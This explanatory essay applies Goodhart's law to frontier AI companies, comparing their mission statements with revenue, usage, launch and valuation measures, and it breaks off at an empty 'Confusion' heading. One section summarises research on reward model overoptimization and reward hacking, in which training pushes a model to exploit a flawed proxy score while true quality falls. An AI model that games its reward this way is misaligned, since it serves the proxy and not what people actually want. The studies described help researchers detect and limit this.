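# Goodhart's law and frontier AI companies: when revenue, usage and product launches stand in for the mission

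## Goodhart's law, the missions of AI companies and the measures they report

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, but versions of the problem are familiar in teaching, hospital management and software engineering. The law is relevant to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the best known of them say they exist to make advanced AI go well for humanity. No one has a way to measure that, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can count their money, customers and products.

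Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented both its mission and measures of its commercial growth when it prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A panel of highlights on the website for the offering lists $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. It also lists more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, also a more than twelvefold rise.

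The contrast alone shows little, because a company that sells shares has to report its finances, and the same website opens with a sentence about securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. But when a decision pits revenue against the long-term benefit of humanity, the company has an auditable figure only for revenue.

### From monetary policy to a proverb

Goodhart stated the original version of the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary management, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Economists had estimated what looked like a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and policymakers hoped to use it to guide policy. The relation broke down soon after they tried. Goodhart generalised that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

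That is narrower than the version most people know. It concerns a correlation that held until someone tried to use it for control, and it does not use the word "target". The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later and from outside economics. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit that wording to Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who published it in 1996, and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, and people now often attribute her sentence to Goodhart.

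The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar idea in the mid-1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, school test scores are a fair guide to learning while teachers aim at general competence, but once teachers aim at the scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse. Campbell's law thus adds damage to the activity itself to the loss of information that Goodhart's law describes. Both could happen at an AI company. Its revenue might stop being a useful measure of progress on its mission, and the pursuit of revenue might also change which models it builds and how soon it releases them.

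Suppose an insurer wants its customers to be healthier. Health is hard to measure, so the insurer tracks daily steps as a proxy measure, an easily measured stand-in for the goal. While the insurer only observes them, steps are quite informative, since people who walk more tend to be fitter. Then it offers a discount for 10,000 steps a day, which makes steps a target. Some customers now pace the kitchen at night to reach 10,000, a few cheat by attaching the counter to a dog, and others give up swimming because the counter doesn't record it.

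Some of those extra steps still do people good, so "tends to" is better than "ceases to". Majka and El-Mhamdi show this with a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the average value of G keeps rising as one selects for higher values of M. For example, when G has twice the variance of ξ and the two are unrelated, G rises by an average of about two-thirds of a point for each extra point of M at the high end. Yet the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls towards zero as the selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because selecting for a higher M still raises G, even though M has become a poor guide to who is doing best.

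They also define a weak case, in which the goal G stalls below its maximum however hard one optimizes M, and a strong case, in which G falls to its minimum. Their example of the strong case requires that the discrepancy have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, and that large discrepancies go together with low values of G. Selecting for a very high M then mostly selects for a very large discrepancy and yields very little G.

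Under Goodhart's law, revenue can be a harmless target for an AI company or a ruinous one, depending on how wide the gap between revenue and mission can get and what accompanies a wide gap. Several distinct mechanisms are also at work, from imperfect correlation to outright gaming. But as Majka and El-Mhamdi point out, in real settings we can observe neither the goal nor the gap between it and the measure.

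### What the companies say they are for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. American non-profits describe their mission in a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service. In its return for 2016, OpenAI gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. The statement about openness was gone by the return for 2018. By the return for 2022, the aim was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return. In the return for 2024, OpenAI shortened its mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable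 work.

The short sentence is close to the one in the charter that OpenAI published in 2018, which also has a good deal about safety, so it seems premature to read the missing "safely" as an admission that OpenAI cares less about safety. The other deletion matters more here, because it removed the statement that OpenAI did not regard financial return as a constraint on its work. The current text has nothing about how money and mission relate.

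Anthropic does not file those returns because it is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit), but it does have certificates of incorporation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, went through copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the 2021 certificate, the company undertakes to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the 2026 prospectus uses almost the same wording. Willison found these documents much less interesting than OpenAI's. The change is small, but it made the purpose harder to check, since one can at least begin to look for technological improvement within a few years.

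The company also has a plainer text for everyday use. Under the heading "Our mission" at the foot of its notice about the share filing, Anthropic (2026) describes its work as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". This wording includes products in the mission, which makes it easier to regard selling them as progress.

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. For years its slogan, the boldest of the three companies', was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined Google DeepMind has since described its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The old slogan at least implied an end point. The current mission statement, like those of the other two companies, could describe almost any year's work, good or bad. None of the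 three statements includes a quantity, a date or a description of failure.

### Why nobody has a gauge for the mission

Part of the trouble is that a company knows a quarter's revenue within weeks of the quarter's end, but may need decades to learn whether a model it released this year left humanity better off. By then, the people who decided to release it will have made hundreds of other decisions based only on measures that were available quickly, such as revenue.

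We also can't observe what would have happened if the company had acted differently. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) cites a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic has looked for a middle way. He may be right, but to judge the company on this argument, we would have to know how AI would have developed without Anthropic, or with a slower Anthropic.

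The same difficulty affects Anthropic's claims of restraint. In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Huamani (2026) recounts a television interview in which Amodei compared AI development to a car that once went 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic had in effect chosen to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to do the work properly. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Both accounts can be true, since a company can double its speed and still go slower than it could. But while outsiders can measure the increase in speed, they have to take the restraint largely on trust.

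A good record is weak evidence about harms that are rare and extreme. Huamani notes that Anthropic's filings for investors contain 93 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If each of a company's major releases carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, which most people would find intolerable, the company would still have a better than four-in-five chance of a spotless record after twenty releases. That record would look the same as one from a company that had run no risk. This is close to the heavy-tailed case above, in which the measure climbs and the discrepancy stays hidden until it is very large.

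Finally, people disagree about what "beneficial" means, and more data would only partly help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded by calling for an industry-wide slowdown, so the two agree that the danger is serious. They seem to disagree about whether a careful company should be building frontier AI in the meantime. Others would ask who gets the benefits. Anthropic has said it is working towards a future in which everyone shares them, and Huamani compares that goal with the wealth the share sale has concentrated in founders, employees and investors. Measuring benefit to humanity would first require deciding how much one person's gain counts against another person's risk.

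### Revenue, usage, launches and valuation

Commercial measures have smaller problems of this kind, and revenue is the most reliable of them. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic took in $16,956 million in the three months to the end of September 2026, against $11,555 million in the previous quarter and $1,382 million a year before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculates that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, which would still be fast in most industries. OpenAI is still private, so its numbers mostly reach the public through leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed person for the US$10 billion figure, which is almost three times that of a year earlier.

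Headlines often give run-rate revenue instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as one month's revenue times twelve. This can be far off when a company's sales change quickly. Anthropic (2025) announced a run rate of over $5 billion in August 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion, according to the final prospectus as summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The run rate was too low in this case, but the same calculation makes a company look larger when it has just had its best month. Run-rate and actual revenue can also give different sizes for the same company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier,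 while four times its actual third-quarter revenue is $40 billion.

Comparing the companies is harder still. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that Anthropic and OpenAI may not measure revenue in the same way, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, an analysis from before the prospectus became public, explains how. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill) through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI books only its own share, roughly 20 cents. Both methods are defensible, but some unknown part of Anthropic's lead comes from the difference.

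Even a perfectly comparable revenue figure would leave out costs. OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges from a programme that matches donations by its employees. The accounts record the donations as a cost, whatever good they do. Similarly, Nolan reports that cheaper models and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, although a customer who pays less for the same help is better off.

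Usage is supposed to be a closer measure than revenue of what a company does for the people its mission is about. OpenAI often reports the number of people who use its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, put at 800 million in October 2025. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and counts customers by what they spend. Rijo lists more than 1,900 above $1 million a year and about 250 above $10 million, as well as the 11,900 above $100,000. He also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which is the ratio of what a group of customers spends now to what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic's customer figures are therefore still measures of revenue. They show that firms are buying much more, but not what the firms' own customers and employees get out of it.

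Anthropic also changed its definition of a large customer. In 2025 it counted accounts with over $100,000 in run-rate revenue, so one busy month could qualify a new customer. The 2026 figure uses revenue over the past twelve months, which is stricter for a customer whose spending is growing. The company deserves some credit for that, but the change means the two series aren't directly comparable. Neither count includes engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product and whether they come back.

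Of the four measures, launches are the least closely tied to a company's mission. Companies usually announce each new model with a list of test scores, and the press treats the announcements as a race. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovered momentum in 2026 to new models, lower prices and AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers with little supervision. The public sees a launch on the day it happens but doesn't see a company hold a model back for two more months of safety tests, so a count of launches doesn't reflect that caution.

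A company's valuation combines all the other measures into a single guess about future profit. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November 2026, after a sale at $83 a share that raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls it the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. The first trade, at $111.50, implied a value of about $2.01 trillion. By the close that had fallen by about $260 billion, to $1.75 trillion, though Anthropic's prospects of benefiting humanity had presumably not changed. Over longer periods the valuation has mostly risen. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion by June 2026, when, according to the website The State of AI, OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion.

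| Measure | Latest figures | What people take it to show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | July to September 2026: Anthropic $17.0 billion, from Nolan; OpenAI $10 billion, from The Straits Times | Customers find the models worth paying for; the company can fund research | Costs, benefits nobody pays for, harm to third parties |
| Usage | Anthropic: over 11,900 customers at $100,000 or more a year, from Rijo; OpenAI: 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, from Altman | AI's benefits are reaching people | Whether users end up better off |
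| Launches | No standard count; companies announce each model separately | Technical progress | Models delayed or withheld; the quality of safety checks |
| Valuation | Anthropic $1.75 trillion on 19 November 2026, from Huamani; OpenAI reportedly raising money at $1.25 trillion, from The Straits Times | Confidence in the company's future | Anything that does not affect shareholders' returns |

Google DeepMind is missing from the table because it is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It has no share price of its own, and Alphabet's published results do not show separately what its models earn. People use those models inside a search engine, a phone or an office program, so it is difficult to say how much of the revenue comes from AI. Google's accounts also overlap with Anthropic's. Google is one of the companies that agreed to buy Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale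 alongside the IPO. Rijo puts Anthropic's spending commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion, so a good part of Anthropic's computing bill will be counted as Google's revenue in later years.

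## Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Every commercial measure in the table above leaves something out, but so does nearly every other measure, and many still work well enough. How much harm an omission does depends on how the measure diverges from the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, but they differ in how bad they can get and what would fix them.

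An invented company, Tern, illustrates all four. It trains frontier AI models and wants to benefit humanity. Suppose we can look up how much anything Tern does actually benefits humanity, but its managers can't, so they use revenue as their measure.

### Regressional Goodhart

Managers who choose whatever scores highest on a measure select partly for the goal and partly for the gap between the measure and the goal. For the simplest case, Manheim and Garrabrant use the same equation as Majka and El-Mhamdi, M = G + noise, with noise that follows a bell curve. An option with a very high M probably has both a high G and noise that raised its score.

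Say Tern has 100 project proposals and can fund one. Its managers know how much revenue each would bring in, and they fund the top earner. Across the proposals, revenue has a correlation of 0.5 with mission value. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the tables in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of the proposals lie within one of the mean.) With a correlation of 0.5, the funded project's mission value should be half as far above the mean, or about 1.25 standard deviations.

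If the managers could have chosen by mission value, they would have gained 2.5. Choosing by revenue loses half of that gain, because revenue also depends on things that don't help the mission, such as a customer's large budget. It is still better than picking at random, which would have gained nothing on average, and the project with the highest revenue is a better bet than the runner-up. If revenue and mission value both follow bell curves, the winner will be worse for the mission than the average proposal only about 8% of the time.

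A larger pool helps, but slowly. If Tern had a hundred times as many proposals, or 10,000, the top earner would be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean on revenue and 1.9 on mission value. The gain in mission value over the smaller pool would be two-thirds of a standard deviation.

The project that earns the most probably isn't the one that best serves the mission. Among 100 proposals, the correlation between revenue and benefit to the mission would have to be about 0.91 for the same proposal to have an even chance of ranking first on both. Gwern warns against making too much of this, since even a nearly perfect correlation will produce two different winners if the pool is big enough. A critic therefore shows very little by pointing out that Tern's most lucrative product isn't its most beneficial one.

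In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post that introduced the four categories, Garrabrant calls the regressional kind by far the most benign and the hardest to avoid. He advises people who face only this problem to keep choosing the option with the highest score, but to expect a result below that score, and to look for a measure that tracks the goal more closely. All the figures above are relative to the average proposal, so if Tern's average proposal does two standard deviations' worth of harm, the winner will probably do harm too.

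### Extremal Goodhart

A relation between measure and goal that holds over the usual range may fail at extreme values, and selecting hard for the measure is a good way of reaching extreme values. Suppose Tern's mission value in a given year is R − 0.05R², where R is its revenue in billions of dollars. In its early years, with revenue of $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion, its mission value comes to 0.95, 1.8, 2.55 and 3.2. The correlation is 0.998. Any analyst would draw a straight line through those points, and here is how the line would do later on:

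| Revenue (billions of dollars) | What the line predicts | True mission value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 5 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 15.25 | 0 |
| 30 | 22.75 | −15 |

Mission value peaks at $10 billion. Beyond that, each extra billion does harm, although Tern as a whole does more good than harm until it reaches $20 billion. At $15 billion it does as much good as it did at $5 billion. Its defenders would then be right that the world is better off with Tern than without it, but its critics would also be right that it should have stopped growing at $10 billion.

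The coefficients are made up, and nobody knows whether any real company has such a curve or where it would fall on one. But there are plausible reasons for a bend. Tern's first customers may be the ones its models help most, and later growth may have to come from riskier uses or earlier releases.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds. In the first, model insufficiency, the true relation stays the same, but people have learned a simplified version of it. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is the state of the world and G′ is the part the simplification left out. For Tern, the omitted part is 0.05R², which is negligible (0.05) when revenue is $1 billion but ruinous (20) when revenue is $20 billion. In the second, a change of regime, the relation itself changes at some threshold a, so that G = M + x below a and G = M + y above it. Tern might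 cross such a threshold when its models become able to help an amateur build a weapon. Even careful study of sales data from weaker models would give no hint of this threshold.

The extreme cases can be rare enough to escape notice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which an AI model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Two of the answers each appear 49% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but it scores highest on the measure because of an irrelevant feature. The measure ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks fine in ordinary use, where average acceptability is about 0.74. If developers train the model hard enough to raise its score, it gives the rare answer nearly every time, and average acceptability falls towards 0.4.

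One remedy is to optimize less. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses quantilization, which means picking at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the very best. Tern could pick from its ten highest-earning proposals. If its managers overestimate mission value by c on average across all 100 proposals, the average error for a random pick from the top ten can't exceed 10c, whereas the error for the single top earner could reach 100c. In the bell-curve example, expected mission value falls modestly, from 1.25 standard deviations to about 0.9. But Tern doesn't know c, and it would first have to find a set of proposals whose average it could trust.

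### Causal Goodhart

Revenue and benefit can rise together for years without revenue causing any of the benefit. At Tern, both depend on how useful the models are. Revenue is R = U + S and benefit is G = U + E, where U is usefulness, S is everything else that brings in money and E is everything else that affects the mission. In the past, products differed a lot in U but hardly at all in S, so the products that earned the most also did the most good.

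Then the board asks for 20% more revenue by the end of the year. Making the models more useful would take longer, so the sales department hires more people and buys more advertising. This raises S, which raises R, but G doesn't change.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions of this. Tern's sales drive is what they call metric manipulation, because it raises the measure without affecting anything connected to the goal. A more generous accounting rule would do the same with less effort. In an intermediary intervention, someone interferes with a link between the goal and the measure. For example, satisfied customers renew their contracts, which brings in revenue, but if Tern makes cancelling difficult, customers may renew whether or not they are satisfied.

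In the remaining version, which is more hopeful, someone acts on the shared cause. If Tern makes all its models more useful, revenue and benefit both go up. But once every product is about equally useful, the differences in revenue between them come mostly from S, so revenue may no longer help Tern decide which product to expand.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant says one can tell causal failures from the others because they disappear when one only selects among existing options and never tries to raise the measure. Revenue might therefore be a reasonable basis for Tern to choose between two finished products but a poor target to set its managers, even though its correlation with the goal is the same in both cases.

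In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim argues that careful people can anticipate regressional and extremal failures, but causal ones tend to appear only once a system is acting in a complicated world. His example is China's campaign against birds that ate crops. The planners had not considered that the birds also ate insect pests. He adds that even randomised trials don't fully solve this problem unless they test every combination of causes.

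### Adversarial Goodhart

Unlike the earlier cases, adversarial Goodhart involves people other than Tern's management, who have their own aims and know what management is measuring. Incentives are the most familiar way this happens. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant model a bounty or bonus by adding M to the person's existing goal. The person then looks for a cause of M that whoever set the incentive overlooked or assumed was fixed.

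If Tern pays its salespeople for revenue booked by the end of June, they can offer discounts to customers who sign in June instead of July. A supplier can agree to buy $1 billion of Tern's services if Tern buys $1 billion of its chips, which raises both companies' revenue. A rival that knows investors compare growth rates can sell at a loss for a few months before it raises money, and Tern may feel it has to do the same.

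People can also exploit a measure when nobody has offered them a bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant base their model of this on Campbell's law. Suppose Tern's board funds the proposals with the highest revenue forecasts, where M = G + X and X is whatever raises the forecast without helping the mission. The head of a division mainly wants a large team, so she looks for proposals with a high T × X, where T is the size of the team. Team size and forecast revenue need not be correlated across all possible proposals, but they are in the ones she submits. When the board picks the highest forecast, it also picks the biggest team, and it may mistakenly conclude that large teams earn more.

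The adversarial category is the least clear of the four. It groups a lying salesman, a clever supplier and an ambitious manager, who all do their damage partly through the other mechanisms. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim acknowledged that it was less clear than the rest and needed more work. The remedies are also weak. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret from the people it is applied to, but Tern could hardly do that with revenue.

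### When the errors have heavy tails

The reassuring results for regressional Goodhart depend on the goal and the error both following bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the equation M = G + error and compared different distributions. With bell curves for both, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls so slowly that they call this a very weak Goodhart's law. If the correlation over the whole population is 0.99, their formula implies that M remains a useful guide until one selects something like the top one in 50 billion.

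When the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting more strictly than the top 14% for the same correlation of 0.99, or about the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Tern picks one proposal in a hundred with a correlation of 0.5, so it would be far outside these limits if its errors were of this kind.

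Beyond those limits, the options with the highest M can have lower values of G. Suppose that G always lies between 0 and 1, that Tern considers only projects with an M of at least 10, and that errors above any high threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. A project with G = 0 qualifies only if its error is at least 10. Such errors average 15, so the average M is also 15. A project with G = 1 qualifies with an error of at least 9. Such errors average 13.5, so the average M is 14.5. Among the projects Tern considers, the worthless ones therefore have a higher M on average.

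As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of G first rises and then falls back to its value without selection. So with independent errors of this kind, the worst outcome is wasted effort. For G to fall without limit, the error has to depend on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error has the heaviest tail where G is worst. At Tern, this would mean that the most harmful products also had the best chance of extremely high sales.

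If instead the goal has a heavier tail than the error, M is an excellent guide to G among the highest scores, because an enormous score is much more likely to come from an enormous G than from an enormous error. Someone who expects a handful of AI projects, perhaps in medicine, to do nearly all the good could use this to defend choosing projects by revenue. They would also have to believe that luck and market power have lighter tails than the benefits, which is debatable, and nobody has measured either tail for an AI company.

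Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign, weak and strong cases build on these results, but in the 2024 paper "strong" meant only that M and G were negatively correlated among the top scorers. The 2025 definition requires G to go to its minimum. The heavy-tailed case in which G returns to its average is therefore strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one. Under the 2025 definitions, Tern's choice among bell-curve proposals is benign, because a larger pool always yields more mission value, and Tern's curve R − 0.05R² is strong.

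Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that when the error depends on the goal, a thinner tail can be less safe. In their example of the strong case, doubling the threshold for M cuts the expected G to about a quarter with a fairly heavy tail and to about a sixteenth with a thinner one.

### What happened when researchers over-optimized on purpose

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law come from AI training. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then optimize the chatbot for the reward model's score, which is a proxy for what people want. OpenAI opens a post explaining this with Goodhart's law, says it has to deal with the problem, and warns against optimizing a proxy too much. OpenAI has therefore known about the problem for years, at least in model training.

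In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

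They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model produces n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. They could also run the gold model on every answer, so they could track both the measure and the goal.

The proxy score climbed throughout, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the optimized answers are from the model's original behaviour and the constants α and β depend on the proxy. Tern's curve has the same shape, since R − 0.05R² equals R(1 − 0.05R). With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores and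 less over-optimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues used the four mechanisms to interpret the fall in the gold score. If the goal follows a bell curve and the noise is independent of it and well behaved, regressional error can slow the rise in the gold score but can't reverse it. The fall must therefore have come from noise that doesn't meet those conditions or from another mechanism. They attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep scoring them higher well past the point where the extra length helps. They didn't expect any adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that were.

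The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes before training has finished one pass through the data. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reused the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They varied the comparison data from 600 to 300,000 pairs and recorded the highest gold score reached with each amount. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. That growth is very slow, since this 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. The formula accounted for roughly 95% to 99% of the variation in the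 peaks. In their theory, developers should let a model move away from its original behaviour only in proportion to the logarithm of the data, because going further risks over-optimization. They compare the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many draws from a bell curve, which is roughly what Tern's managers do with their proposals.

There is some evidence that optimizing an imperfect measure doesn't have to end badly if the process includes a good reason to stop. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live* (2026) describes an optimizer for the software that surrounds an AI agent. In one test environment, where an exact check determined whether the agent had completed its task, the optimizer made real improvements. In a simulated web shop, where the score was easier to game, it found no general change worth making and left the agent as it was.

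### From training a model to running a company

The arithmetic of selection is the same for projects as for chatbot answers. The limit that Aouad and colleagues found should also apply to choosing projects, in some form. However hard they optimized, they could get only as much true reward as their information about the goal allowed. A company that learns a lot about its revenue and very little about its effect on humanity is poorly placed to improve that effect by pushing harder on revenue.

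The quantities measured in models don't carry over to companies. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarizing text, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats (a unit of distance between probability distributions) before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would have to choose the best of about 60,000 answers to move that far. By the same formula, Tern's choice of one project in 100 comes to only 3.6 nats, but this doesn't show that Tern has plenty of room. Gao and colleagues found that these two methods used up the distance at such different rates that it couldn't be used to compare them, and it would be even less useful for comparing a training run with a company's decisions. The 3.6 nats also cover only one choice, while companies make such choices repeatedly and promote the people who are best at raising the measure.

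In the experiment, the researchers could see when the gold score began to fall, but Tern's managers have no gold score. The gold model was also a stand-in, because the people whose preferences it imitated may not have chosen what they really wanted. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

Companies have some advantages over training processes. A training process generally optimises one fixed score, while a company has several measures, employees who can object or resign, and directors who can change course. Revenue, unlike a reward score, can also fund safety research.

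A less comforting difference is that people can game their proxies, which the models of 2022 couldn't do. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear in a set order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. That order seems wrong for companies, since a salesperson on commission can pad the figures in the first quarter without much optimizing power. Causal failures should also be more common in companies, because a company acts on customers and competitors who respond, while a reward model in training only produces scores.

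### Does the law predict anything?

A sceptic could object that Goodhart's law is too convenient, because people name one of the four mechanisms when a company goes wrong and don't mention the law when a company does well. This is a fair criticism of the proverb, since the claim that measures "tend to" fail is compatible with almost any outcome.

The mechanisms are more useful, since each implies a different pattern, and researchers have predicted at least one such pattern in advance. Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 to test it, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. For a company like Tern, the following observations would help to tell the mechanisms apart:

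| Mechanism | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Top earners do less for the mission than their revenue suggests, but still more than middling earners | Top earners do as much as their revenue suggests, or less than middling earners |
| Extremal | Mission value follows revenue over the usual range, then levels off or falls at record revenue, with no change in sales methods or incentives | The usual relation continues at record revenue |
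| Causal | A sales drive raises revenue and leaves mission value unchanged | Mission value rises as much as it did when revenue grew without a push |
| Adversarial | The gap opens after people learn of the measure, and mainly where they gain from it, as when deals bunch just before a bonus deadline | The gap is just as wide where nobody knows of the measure or gains from it |

Tern could test for causal Goodhart quite cheaply by adding sales staff in some randomly chosen regions and comparing how customers fare there and elsewhere. It could look for adversarial Goodhart by checking the dates on its contracts, without measuring mission value. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are harder to test for, because someone has to assess what the projects did for the mission without looking at what they earned.

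Revenue could also pass all these tests. If Tern had paid people for years to raise revenue, and independent assessments of mission value kept pace with it at record levels, then revenue would be a good target for Tern and Goodhart's law would not apply. For real AI companies, the sceptic is right about the most important case. Without an independent measure of the mission, neither critics nor the company can show whether mission value has started to fall as revenue rises.

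## How a stand-in becomes the goal inside an organisation

Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, has grown past the point where extra revenue helps its mission. Most of its managers joined because they cared about that mission, yet they release a new model two months before the safety team finishes its tests. They may have come to think that a successful release is the same thing as benefiting humanity. They may see the difference but have bonuses that depend on the release date. Or they may have no bonus at stake but go ahead because a rival is about to release its own model.

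Confusion, incentive and competition can each lead to mission drift, a lasting shift in what an organisation does, away from its stated purpose. We can tell them apart by asking what would make Tern's managers let the safety team finish before releasing the model. Managers who were following an incentive would wait if Tern cancelled the bonuses, and managers who feared losing to the rival would wait if it closed down. Confused managers would release the model in either case. The four Goodhart mechanisms explain how revenue stops being a good measure of progress on the mission, while these three routes explain why people who care about the mission might keep pursuing revenue after that.

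### Confusion

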